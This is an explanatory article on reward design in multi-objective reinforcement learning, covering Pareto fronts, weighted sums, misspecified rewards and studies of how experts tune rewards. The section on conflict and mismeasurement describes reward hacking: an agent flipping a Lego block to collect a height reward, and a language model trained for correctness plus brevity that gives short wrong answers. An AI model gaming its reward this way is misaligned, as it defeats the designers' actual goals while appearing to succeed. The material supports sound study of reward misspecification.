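# Reward functions with several objectives or vague goals in reinforcement learning: weighted sums, Pareto methods and unintended behaviour

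## Rewards, conflicting objectives and imperfect measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. After each decision the program receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. Engineers have used the method to play games, control robots and train language models. Designers specify what they want the program to achieve through the reward function, the rule that produces the reward. This rule is hard to write because most tasks have several aims that conflict, such as speed and safety, and some aims, such as "be helpful" or "treat the patient well", have no obvious measure.

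### Agents, rewards and returns

The learner is called the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each time step the agent observes the state, a description of the present situation, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. For example, the agent might be a courier robot that carries medicines around a hospital. Its state might include its position, speed, battery charge and the positions of people nearby. Its actions are to steer, accelerate or brake, and it might receive a reward of 10 for each delivery. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A policy can involve chance. When someone steps into the corridor, the robot might brake with probability 0.9 and swerve with probability 0.1.

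A reward covers one step, while training aims to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards over a whole run. The action that earns the most reward now may not lead to the highest return. *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook by Bista (2026), describes a drone that provides wireless coverage and is running low on battery. Hovering over a dense cluster of users earns the most reward now, but the drone may soon lose power and fail its mission. Flying off to recharge earns less reward at first but can bring a higher return.

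Later rewards usually count for less. For every step of delay, the calculation multiplies a reward by a discount factor, gamma (γ), between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a delivery worth 10 adds 8.1 to the return if the courier completes it on the third step and about 3.5 if on the eleventh. At γ = 0, only the next reward matters. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step, forever, adds up to 10 when γ is 0.9. Discounting also favours speed, so a designer who sets γ is also deciding how much speed matters, perhaps without noticing.

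Chance affects what happens in a run, so the same policy will produce different returns in different runs. Researchers therefore usually judge a policy by its expected return, the average over many runs.

The mathematical model behind all this is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of:

- a set of states and a set of actions;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action;
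- a distribution over starting states;
- a discount factor;
- a reward function, which depends on the state, the action and the next state.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state and action contain all the information from the past that is relevant to what happens next. Whether this holds depends on what the designer includes in the state. In Bista's example, a single camera image does not show how fast a robot is moving, so two identical images can lead to different results after the same action. The choice of state also limits what the designer can reward. If the courier's state leaves out the position of bystanders, no reward function based on that state can penalise passing too close to them.

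### Several objectives at once

The reward function of an ordinary MDP returns one number, but most real decisions involve more than one aim. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) use the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, whose operators want to generate power, supply farmers with water and avoid floods. An engineer would commonly combine these aims into one number by rewarding power, penalising each step in which irrigation falls short and heavily penalising a flood. The engineer then trains the agent, looks at what it does, and adjusts the rewards and penalties until the behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues call this "semi-blind", since the engineer sees only the few settings tried and may stop far from the best one. They also object that the engineer ends up deciding a trade-off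 that somebody else should decide, in this case perhaps a government.

The alternative is to keep the objectives separate. In a multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP), the reward function returns a vector reward, a list with one number for each objective. The states, actions, transitions and discount factor are the same as in an ordinary Markov decision process. Discounting and averaging apply to each entry separately, so a policy's expected return is also a list.

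Keeping objectives separate makes a decision easier to question afterwards. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that smashes a vase. If the agent was trained on a single number, its designers can learn only that swerving would have lowered the value by, say, 3.451. With separate objectives, they could learn that swerving would have almost eliminated the risk to the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%. They might then decide that the estimate about the dog was wrong, or that it was right but the agent should have accepted the risk. These faults need different fixes, and the designers couldn't tell from the single number which one had occurred.

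The list no longer provides a ranking. Suppose the hospital is choosing among four policies for its courier. It has scored each policy for speed and safety, averaged over many runs, with higher scores being better.

| Policy | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 1 |
| Moderate | 5 | 4 |
| Cautious | 1 | 10 |
| Clumsy | 4 | 3 |

The moderate policy beats the clumsy one on speed (5 against 4) and safety (4 against 3), so nobody who cares about these two objectives has a reason to choose the clumsy one. One policy dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one, so the moderate policy dominates the clumsy one.

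The other three policies can't be ranked this way. Fast scores higher than moderate on speed but lower on safety, and moderate compares with cautious in the same way. These three make up the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. This assumes that the hospital must pick one of the four policies and keep to it, since alternating between them from run to run would create new average scores. Whether a policy is on the front also depends on which others are available. Only moderate dominates clumsy, because fast is less safe than clumsy and cautious is slower. Without moderate, clumsy would join the front even though its scores hadn't changed.

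To choose a policy from the front, the hospital needs a utility function, which assigns each pair of scores a single number for how good it is to the user. All the policies can then be ranked by that number. The simplest utility function multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results, but a utility function can also be nonlinear. The front is useful even before anyone has chosen a utility function, because it contains a best policy for any utility function that increases with every objective.

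Even accurate scores can leave out important details of a policy's behaviour. Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, built a small grid world in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. They placed the treasures so that policies next to each other on the Pareto front, with similar scores for treasure and time, could behave quite differently, one heading left and the other right. If the right-hand side of the map represented riskier international waters, a naval commander would care a great deal which policy was in use. Ideally the designers would have made location a third objective, but Mone and colleagues point out that designers often do not know in advance which details of behaviour will matter.

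### Conflict and mismeasurement

If the scores in the courier's table are right, the fast option really is faster and less safe, so the hospital faces a conflict between objectives. Better instruments would not resolve it. The hospital has to decide how much safety to give up for how much speed.

Suppose the safety score comes from a bumper sensor that counts collisions. A courier that skims past patients on crutches without touching them gets a perfect score. Even if the staff agree completely on how to trade speed against safety, they could still end up with a courier that frightens people, because the score measures something narrower than what they meant by safety. The error also affects comparisons between policies. If counting near misses lowered moderate's safety score from 4 to 2, moderate would no longer dominate clumsy, and the hospital would have discarded clumsy for a bad reason.

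Discussions of reward design often treat conflicting objectives and imperfect measures as one problem, although the remedies differ. Resolving a conflict requires someone with the authority to decide which objectives matter more, whereas designers can deal with an imperfect measure by improving it or relying on it less.

The true reward ranks behaviour as the designers want it ranked, but it is usually not available during training. The agent trains instead on a proxy reward, and a mismatch between the two is called reward misspecification. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, give the example of a recommender system. Its engineers may care about users' well-being, but because that is difficult to measure, they optimise clicks or viewing time.

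Reward hacking, or specification gaming, is behaviour that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward or failing to achieve its purpose. DeepMind (2020) describes an agent whose task was to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face when the agent was not touching the block. Instead of lifting the red block onto the blue one, which is fairly hard, the agent flipped it over so that its bottom face was on top, and collected the reward. The learning worked as it should, but the height of that face was a reasonable sign of stacking only until the agent searched for other ways to raise it.

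Misspecification does not always have this result. Pan and colleagues wrote nine deliberately misspecified rewards for simulated tasks, and the true reward fell in five of them. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether a proxy could mislead. It calls a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if switching from some policy to another raises the expected proxy return and lowers the expected true return. For example, suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, the pair is not hackable, because choosing rooms with a higher total proxy reward never lowers the total true reward. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms, the pair is hackable, because cleaning only the attic has a higher proxy reward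 than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but a lower true reward (1 against 2).

The test is strict, and few proxies pass it when policies can act at random. It also concerns only what could happen. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a pair of rewards is hackable does not show whether the trained policy will be beneficial, harmful or disastrous. A later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. Hacking occurs if the policy that is best by the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This comparison is more practical for a hospital that already has a working courier, since it shows whether optimising the new reward would leave the hospital worse off.

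### When several measures stand in for one aim

Most real projects involve both conflicting objectives and imperfect measures, because designers usually replace a vague goal with several quantities they can measure. For a hospital courier robot, "safe" becomes the number of collisions and near misses, distance from people, and speed near beds. None of these is the same as safety. For example, a robot that keeps its distance from everyone may block a doorway for hours. The measures can also conflict with each other. The designer then has to combine them, and the combination is itself a proxy that can be wrong.

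Pan and colleagues sort misspecified rewards by the type of error. In their traffic control example, the true reward combines commuting time and acceleration (hard acceleration raises carbon emissions). An "ontological" error uses a different quantity for the same concept, such as the average velocity of cars instead of commuting time. A "scope" error measures the right quantity over too small an area, such as the highways alone, which can push congestion into local streets. "Misweighting" means that the proxy contains the right quantities but gives one of them too little importance. Here every measure is sound, and the mistake lies in how the designer settled the conflict. A reward whose weights misstate what people want is therefore also misspecified, so the two problems are harder to separate in practice than in the courier's table.

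Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained a small language model on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for a short one. Asked for the remainder when 46 to the power 925 is divided by 21, a model trained on correctness alone worked out the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens (word fragments). The model trained on the sum of the two rewards produced eight tokens and the wrong answer, 1. Both measures scored this answer accurately, giving it the reward for brevity and nothing for correctness. But the sum rewarded a short wrong answer as much as a long correct one, and brevity was far easier to achieve.

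Classical multi-objective methods treat the stated objectives as legitimate things to trade off, so any point on the Pareto front is a reasonable choice for somebody. Li and colleagues argue that a place on the front guarantees much less when the objectives are stand-ins for an unknown true reward. For example, if a problem has no answer that is both short and correct, a short wrong answer that nobody would want can still be on the front, because any answer as short is also wrong.

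A designer naturally starts by turning the vague aims into measurable objectives and asking what each measure misses. The next step is to combine the objectives, using a weighted sum, a non-linear rule, or limits on some objectives while the agent maximises another. A designer who does not want to fix the trade-off in advance can compute a set of policies and let the user choose. If the resulting reward comes too rarely for the agent to learn from, the designer may add smaller rewards for intermediate progress, taking care that they do not change the goal. Training optimises the whole reward, including any remaining errors, so the last step is to test the trained agent against evidence that was not part of the reward.

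## Turning vague aims into stated objectives

Before an engineer can write a reward for the hospital's courier robot, someone has to decide which outcomes to measure and how to use each measurement. Textbooks give this step little space. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that the standard introduction to reinforcement learning spends only four paragraphs on designing a reward when no performance measure exists.

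### Writing a full specification

Designers can start by listing every outcome that matters to the people the agent will affect. For a self-driving car, Knox and colleagues list progress to the destination, driving time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. An agent does not optimise for anything missing from its reward, so a car rewarded only for progress may accelerate and brake harshly. Counting an outcome twice also distorts the result, as when penalties for collisions and for repair costs both cover damage to the car.

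The next step is to decide whether each item is a goal, a limit or a hint. A goal is something worth having more of, such as deliveries. A limit is a level the agent must respect, such as a maximum speed near beds. A hint rewards behaviour that usually helps the agent reach a goal, such as keeping to the middle of the corridor. Hints are easy to mistake for goals. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and found that 13 used hints, which rewarded behaviour such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking and not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. It can be worthwhile to give up some of one goal to gain more of another, but never to collect more reward from a hint. Designers should therefore record hints separately from the true reward. Knox and colleagues looked closely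 at eight of the papers with hints, and none had done this.

Even an obvious goal can be hard to measure. Suppose one taxi service always drops its passengers off halfway, while another completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. A reward for the proportion of the route covered gives both services the same average, although Knox and colleagues would much prefer to use the second.

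Designers also need to name who decides. The stakeholders in a self-driving car include passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and residents, and the weight each deserves may vary by region. Designers can make these interests comparable by pricing every outcome in money. Some prices already exist. In 2020, for example, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million. People may still disagree once outcomes are priced, but they can argue about an amount they understand instead of an abstract weight.

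Finally, the designers should write down the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a run. The last two can change which behaviour is best. Suppose the courier loses 0.1 at every step, earns 10 for a delivery and loses 10 for a collision, which ends the run. It is 25 seconds from its destination, and there is no discounting. At ten steps a second, finishing the delivery brings a return of −15, so driving straight into the nearest wall is better, because it brings about −10. At five steps a second, with the same reward function, finishing brings −2.5 and is the better choice. Of the 10 papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one described all four items thoroughly. For the other nine, they had to write to the researchers.

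### Checking the reward against human judgement

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks that designers can make on a reward.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward includes hints, with no guarantee that they leave the goal unchanged |
| Preference order | People agree that one run is better, but another earns a higher return |
| Risk tolerance | A gamble that people would refuse earns a higher expected return than playing safe |
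| Loopholes | The trained agent keeps doing something undesirable that raises its return |
| Missing outcomes | Something people care about has no effect on the reward |
| Redundant outcomes | Two terms count the same outcome |
| Trial and error | The designers tuned the reward to make their agent perform better |
| Incomplete description | The write-up omits part of the specification |

A reward is faulty if it has problems with shaping, preference order, risk tolerance or loopholes. The other signs are only warnings that the reward needs a closer look.

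The check on preference order needs no training at all. The designer picks two runs that almost everyone would rank the same way and calculates the return of each. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. One of the rewards they tested came from the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator. It gives 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage, 2 for moving fully onto the pavement and 2 for moving fully into the opposite lane. On a 1 km route at 60 km/h, the returns are:

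- parked: 0;
- crash halfway, after leaving the lane: 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 ≈ 501;
- safe arrival: 1,000 + 3 = 1,003.

The crash scores 501 points more than staying parked. Knox and colleagues could make this comparison for nine papers, and the crash scored higher in seven of them.

Raising the collision penalty to 502 would put the order right, since the crash would then return about −1. The reward would still be reckless, and the check on risk tolerance shows why. It looks for the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

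G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

If parking returns 0, a successful trip 1,003 and a crash −1, driving and parking have the same expected return when the probability of success, p, is about 0.001. Driving would beat parking even if the car crashed on 99.8% of its trips. If the public would accept one crash in 10,000 trips, a crash has to return about −10 million. Engineers can therefore set the crash return by asking stakeholders how many crashes are tolerable.

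The two rewards with the right preference order both failed on risk. One, for crossing road junctions, gave −10.1 for a crash, −1 for never setting off and 0.8 for success, so driving scored better on average than staying put if the car made more than about five successful crossings per crash. Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk 16- and 17-year-olds crash in the United States. Under all nine rewards, driving still scored better than not driving at crash rates at least about 2,000 times higher than that. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real safety standards do not apply. The calculations rest on assumptions about speeds and distances, but reasonable changes to them would not close gaps this large.

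One defence of such small penalties is that a large one may teach an agent that still drives badly never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raise the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value. In both cases the true reward stays fixed while the agent learns.

### What happens when experts use trial and error

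Researchers behind eight publications described their reward design process to Knox and colleagues, and all had used trial and error. These researchers wrote a linear reward (a weighted sum of several terms), trained an agent on it, and adjusted the weights or terms until the agent behaved acceptably. Knox and colleagues object that this changes the problem to suit one attempt at solving it. They accept trial and error for tuning hints, and when watching the agent teaches the designers something new about what they want.

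Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested the consequences in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* with 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, from four US universities. The agent moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which it was not hungry. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards: for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

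A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise would have matched the true score exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Yet 97% of participants added hints, and 53% submitted an invalid reward, meaning one whose best policy fell short of the best possible true score in at least one grid layout. Many of these faults did not appear in easy layouts. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards were valid, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

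The main cause was a misunderstanding of what a reward does. Most participants (83%) graded how good each situation was, and only 30% remarked on how rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. This ranking looks sensible, but an agent standing by the water collects 0.3 at nearly every step, and the best policy is to stay there drinking and never eat.

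Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, where a reward works with one algorithm or group of settings but fails with others. They retrained agents on every reward that participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 over all of training and submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

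A larger experiment without participants gave similar results. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by the true score of the agents trained on them, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. So a reward that works well in one experiment may not work well in the next. Booth and colleagues advise defining both the reward and the discount factor twice, once to state the problem and once to help the algorithm learn. Designers can then tune the second version freely and judge the result by the first.

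The evidence comes from a single toy problem, but that problem was easier than most real tasks because it had only four numbers to set and everyone knew the true score.

### Tools for designers

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the check on preference order into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. (A trajectory is the record of one run.) A person compares pairs of runs, and the designer calculates which run in each pair earns the higher return. The coefficient measures how well the two sets of answers agree:

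σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The result runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Without ties, it is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders.

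For example, suppose a safe drive returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A policy that arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than staying parked. If someone would rather stay parked than take that gamble, their ranking differs from the reward's on one of the six possible pairs of these four options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Changing the crash to −100 lowers the gamble's expected return to −1 and raises the coefficient to 1. But a coefficient of 1 shows agreement only on the pairs that the person saw. Under the new reward, a car that crashes on 5% of its trips still has a higher expected return than a parked one. The coefficient also weights every pair equally, so a mistake about a fatal crash lowers it no more than a mistake about a slightly jerky turn.

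In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the coefficient helps people set weights. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft must land between two flags. They watched 15 pairs of clips in which an expert had marked the better landing. Everyone saw the return of each clip under their current weights, and six of the eleven also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the rewards from these six landed on the pad 63% of the time, against 20% for the other five, and the six reported a 30% lower workload. The difference in landings was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but with groups this small its size is very uncertain. Even with the coefficient, participants changed their weights 44 times on average, and their agents landed less often than agents trained on Lunar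 Lander's own reward, which landed 100% of the time.

Another approach is to design rewards for one environment at a time. A designer who tunes one reward for several environments often fixes the behaviour in one and breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people design a separate reward for each environment, then treated these rewards as evidence about a single underlying one. They tested this with 30 people on grid worlds and 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. On average, designing the rewards separately took 51.4% less time than designing one for all the environments. It also reduced regret, the true reward lost by not behaving optimally, by 69.8% in new environments.

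The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five features that mattered. When every environment contained all five, people faced the full trade-off each time and gained little from treating the environments separately. Ratner and colleagues also showed participants the path the robot should take and asked for a reward that would produce it. The results therefore apply to people who already know what good behaviour looks like. A hospital would still have to decide how close a courier robot may pass to a patient.

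Software can also help by finding situations that designers have not considered. Booth and colleagues describe a method by He and Dragan (2021) that searches for environments where the current reward encourages the wrong behaviour and shows them to the designer, who can then revise the reward. Language models can now write and revise rewards too. One such system, described in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), screens candidate rewards by checking that successful runs score higher than failed ones.

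### Learning several objectives from comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour even when they cannot put numbers on it, so an algorithm can learn a reward from their comparisons of an agent's runs. The usual method assumes that each run has a single hidden utility, u, and that a person prefers run A to run B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(u_A − u_B)). Equal utilities give a 50% chance, and the chance rises as A's utility increases relative to B's.

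This model has no place for someone who sees a fast, risky run beside a slow, safe one and cannot say which is better. Researchers commonly discard such answers. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, keep them, because they show where the objectives conflict. In their model each run has a utility for each of d objectives, and a person can give four answers. Each answer receives a score based on the differences in utility between the two runs:

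- the first is better: half the sum of the differences;
- the second is better: minus half the sum;
- they are equally good: a constant, α;
- they are incomparable: β + κ√d × the standard deviation of the differences.

The constants α and β describe how readily the person gives the last two answers, and κ how sensitive the person is to conflict. The probability of an answer is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four scores. The courier policies from the introduction give an example if their scores for speed and safety are treated as utilities. Fast (10 for speed, 1 for safety) differs from cautious (1 and 10) by 9 and −9. These differences have a sum of 0 and a standard deviation of 9, so "incomparable" scores β + 12.7κ, while a preference for either policy scores 0. Moderate beats clumsy by 1 on each objective, so the standard deviation is 0 and there is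 no sign of conflict.

Drago and colleagues then ask what an algorithm could learn from unlimited comparisons. They assume that people really do answer as the model describes, that the designer knows how many objectives there are, that utilities are linear in known features of the runs, and that the comparisons are varied enough. The sum of the objectives can then always be recovered. The individual objectives are a different matter:

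- With one objective, the comparisons determine the utility completely.
- With two, they leave open which objective is which and how strongly the two conflict. If the designer assumes that κ is twice its true value, the learned "speed" will be three-quarters speed and one-quarter safety.
- With three or more, infinitely many mixtures of the objectives would produce exactly the same answers, so a learned objective may not correspond to anything the designers had in mind.

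The learned objectives can still lead to good policies. Suppose the designer gives them weights that add up to 1 and trains an agent on the weighted sum. If the assumed κ is at least as large as the true one, equal weights produce a policy that is also best for the sum of the true objectives. Other weights produce a policy on the Pareto front of the true objectives, as long as their distance from equal weights is less than 1/√(d(d − 1)). With two objectives (d = 2), this covers any positive weights.

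With three objectives, the safe distance is about 0.41. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 fall well inside it, while 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 fall outside. Beyond that distance the guarantee is weaker, because another policy might beat the chosen one on all three objectives at once, though not by more than a quarter of the largest range that any objective can take. With more than three objectives, the safe distance shrinks further, and the theorem gives no bound outside it.

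These guarantees apply to the policies the method finds, but it may miss other parts of the Pareto front. Drago and colleagues also prove that with two or more objectives, fitting any model that treats the four answers sensibly is a non-convex problem, so an algorithm may stop at a suboptimal solution. A person may also answer "incomparable" out of confusion, which the model would count as a conflict.

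A designer who only wants a reasonable compromise may not mind that each learned objective mixes several aims. This mixing matters much more to a hospital that wants to set a limit on safety, because it has to know which number measures safety. Some researchers therefore ask people to compare runs on one objective at a time.

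## Combining objectives by a weighted sum

Once the hospital has separate rewards for its courier's speed and safety, the usual way to combine them is a weighted sum. If there are d objectives, each with a fixed weight w, the agent trains on a single reward at every step:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_d r_d

Suppose both weights are 0.5. A step that earns 2 for speed and −1 for a near miss then has a reward of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

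### Why any standard algorithm works

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains that a weighted sum turns a problem with several objectives into an ordinary MDP. Because returns are sums and expected returns are averages, weighting the rewards at each step and adding them up gives the same total as adding up each objective separately and weighting the totals. The states, actions and transitions stay the same, so any algorithm designed for a single reward works without changes. With non-linear rules, the order of these steps generally affects the result. For example, the square of a sum generally differs from the sum of the squares.

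The objectives must share one environment, however. Suppose the hospital has two models of how visitors move through its corridors and wants a courier that does well on average across both. The formula looks the same, but Grand-Clément notes that maximising it is NP-hard even with two models and equal weights, so there is no known efficient method that always works.

Only the ratio between the weights affects how policies are ranked. Weights of 3 and 1 give the same ranking as 0.75 and 0.25, because dividing both weights by 4 also divides every return by 4. Designers therefore often choose weights that add up to 1. With two objectives, such as speed and safety, they then only need to choose the weight w for speed, and safety gets 1 − w.

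### Weights and units

The three courier policies on the Pareto front have these weighted scores:

- fast (10 for speed, 1 for safety): 10w + (1 − w) = 1 + 9w
- moderate (5 and 4): 5w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + w
- cautious (1 and 10): w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 9w

Cautious has the highest score when w is below 0.5, and fast when w is above 0.5. Moderate never has the highest score, because it scores higher than fast only when w is below 0.375 and higher than cautious only when w is above 0.6. A designer who gradually raises w will see the courier's speed jump from 1 to 10 as w passes 0.5, and could easily mistake this for a fault in the training.

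A compromise can win if it scores well enough on both objectives. A courier that hurries only in empty corridors might score 7 for both speed and safety. Its weighted score would then be 7 whatever the weights, so it would win whenever w was between one-third and two-thirds. The moderate courier loses because, on a graph of speed against safety, its point lies below the straight line between the fast and cautious couriers.

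The appropriate weights also depend on the units in which each objective is measured. Suppose the hospital now records safety in units ten times smaller, so that the safety scores become 10, 40 and 100. With equal weights, fast scores 10, moderate 22.5 and cautious 50.5. Cautious now wins, although the couriers' behaviour is the same as when it tied with fast. To restore the tie, the designer has to weight speed ten times as heavily as safety.

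Equal weights therefore do not mean equal importance. A weight makes sense only as a rate of exchange between two units. If speed is measured in deliveries per hour and safety in near misses avoided, weights of 1 and 0.5 mean that the hospital would give up half a delivery per hour to avoid one near miss. One way to find such rates is to price outcomes in money, as Knox and colleagues suggest.

A common shortcut is to rescale each objective so that the worst available policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. This removes the units but makes the result depend on which policies are being compared. After rescaling, the fast policy scores 1 for speed and 0 for safety, the cautious policy scores 0 and 1, and the two tie under equal weights. Suppose someone then adds a reckless policy with a speed of 10 and a safety score of −40. Nobody would choose it, since the fast policy is equally quick and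 much safer. But it widens the safety range, which raises the fast policy's rescaled safety score from 0 to 0.82. The fast policy now averages 0.91 against 0.5 for the cautious one, so adding the reckless policy has broken the tie.

Some non-linear rules avoid the problem with units. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, mention the Nash social welfare function, which multiplies the d scores together and takes the d-th root. Counting safety in finer units multiplies every policy's result by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. However, the problem then no longer reduces to an ordinary MDP.

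### Random policies and the Pareto front

If policies may involve chance, the weighted sum is right to reject the moderate courier, even though it seems a reasonable compromise. Suppose the hospital tosses a coin before each run and uses the fast policy on heads and the cautious one on tails. Average speed is then (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5, and average safety is also 5.5. This beats the moderate policy on both objectives, so the moderate policy is no longer on the Pareto front.

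The argument holds for any finite MDP. By mixing two policies in different proportions, a designer can reach every average outcome on the straight line between their outcomes. The set of reachable outcomes is therefore convex (it has no dents). *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) credits this result to Lu and colleagues (2022) and shows that the set is also a polytope, a shape with corners and flat sides, which is a polygon when there are two objectives. Grand-Clément adds that every corner belongs to a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. A single policy that randomises its action in each state can also produce the same averages as choosing between policies at random before each run.

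Every point on the front of such a shape is optimal for some choice of weights. On the graph of speed against safety, points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and a higher score moves the line outwards. The best policies are where the line last touches the polygon. Changing the weights tilts the line, and because the polygon has no dents, each point on the front is a last point of contact at some tilt.

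Conversely, if every weight is positive, any policy that maximises the weighted sum is on the Pareto front, since a policy that dominated it would have a higher score. This can fail if a weight is zero. For example, if safety has zero weight, the reckless courier ties with the fast one, even though the fast one dominates it.

But training may not produce a particular policy even when that policy is optimal for some weights. At w = 0.5, fast and cautious both score 5.5, and so does every mixture of them, so maximising the weighted sum does not favour the even mixture over either extreme. At any other w, one of the extremes scores highest. Qiu and colleagues describe the same difficulty with two actions, one scoring 0.2 and 0.8 on the two objectives and the other 0.8 and 0.2. The difficulty affects every point on the front that is not a corner, because such a point lies on a flat side, and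 any weights that make it optimal make the whole side optimal. Qiu and colleagues therefore prefer a non-linear rule that minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best possible scores, since different weights then select different points along a flat side.

How much this matters depends on the task. An agent with many states has an enormous number of deterministic policies, so the corners may be close enough together that a designer can always find one near the desired trade-off. When there are only a few distinct options, as in the courier's table, the gaps between corners are wide.

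Random policies also have practical drawbacks. Grand-Clément points out that in healthcare it may be hard to explain to practitioners why a random number generator chose a patient's treatment. The average score can also differ from the score of every individual run. If the hospital tosses a coin before each run, half of the runs are fast and unsafe, the other half are slow and safe, and none scores 5.5 for both objectives. If the hospital rules out random policies for these reasons, the convexity argument no longer applies. Qiu and colleagues prove that some policies on the front may then not be optimal for any weights, as is the case for Moderate.

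### Ranking every policy

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that in one important sense a designer cannot get around the limits of weighted sums with a cleverer reward. They consider any rule that ranks all policies by their expected returns on several objectives. If a single Markovian reward, one that depends only on the current state and action, puts the policies in the same order with the environment and discount factor unchanged, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. The weights can be any real numbers, including negative ones.

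The coin toss shows why a single reward cannot reproduce a non-linear rule such as judging each policy by its worse objective. Under any single reward, the expected return of a coin toss between two policies is the average of their expected returns, so if the fast and cautious policies tie, the coin toss must tie with both. Under the worse-objective rule, the fast and cautious policies both score 1, but the coin toss scores 5.5.

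The full proof has four steps:

1. Describe each policy by a list of frequencies: how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. To find its expected return under any Markovian reward, multiply each frequency by the reward for that state and action, and add the results. The expected return is therefore a linear function of the frequencies.
2. Suppose that a single reward R reproduces the rule's ranking. The rule uses only the returns on the separate objectives, so two policies with equal returns on every objective must tie. They must therefore have the same expected return under R.
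3. It follows that a change in the frequencies that leaves the return on every objective the same also leaves the return under R the same. Policies can vary in enough directions for this to hold for every kind of change that the environment allows.
4. In linear algebra, a linear function that stays constant whenever several others do must be a weighted sum of them, apart from an added constant, which does not affect the ranking. The return under R is therefore a weighted sum of the returns on the objectives.

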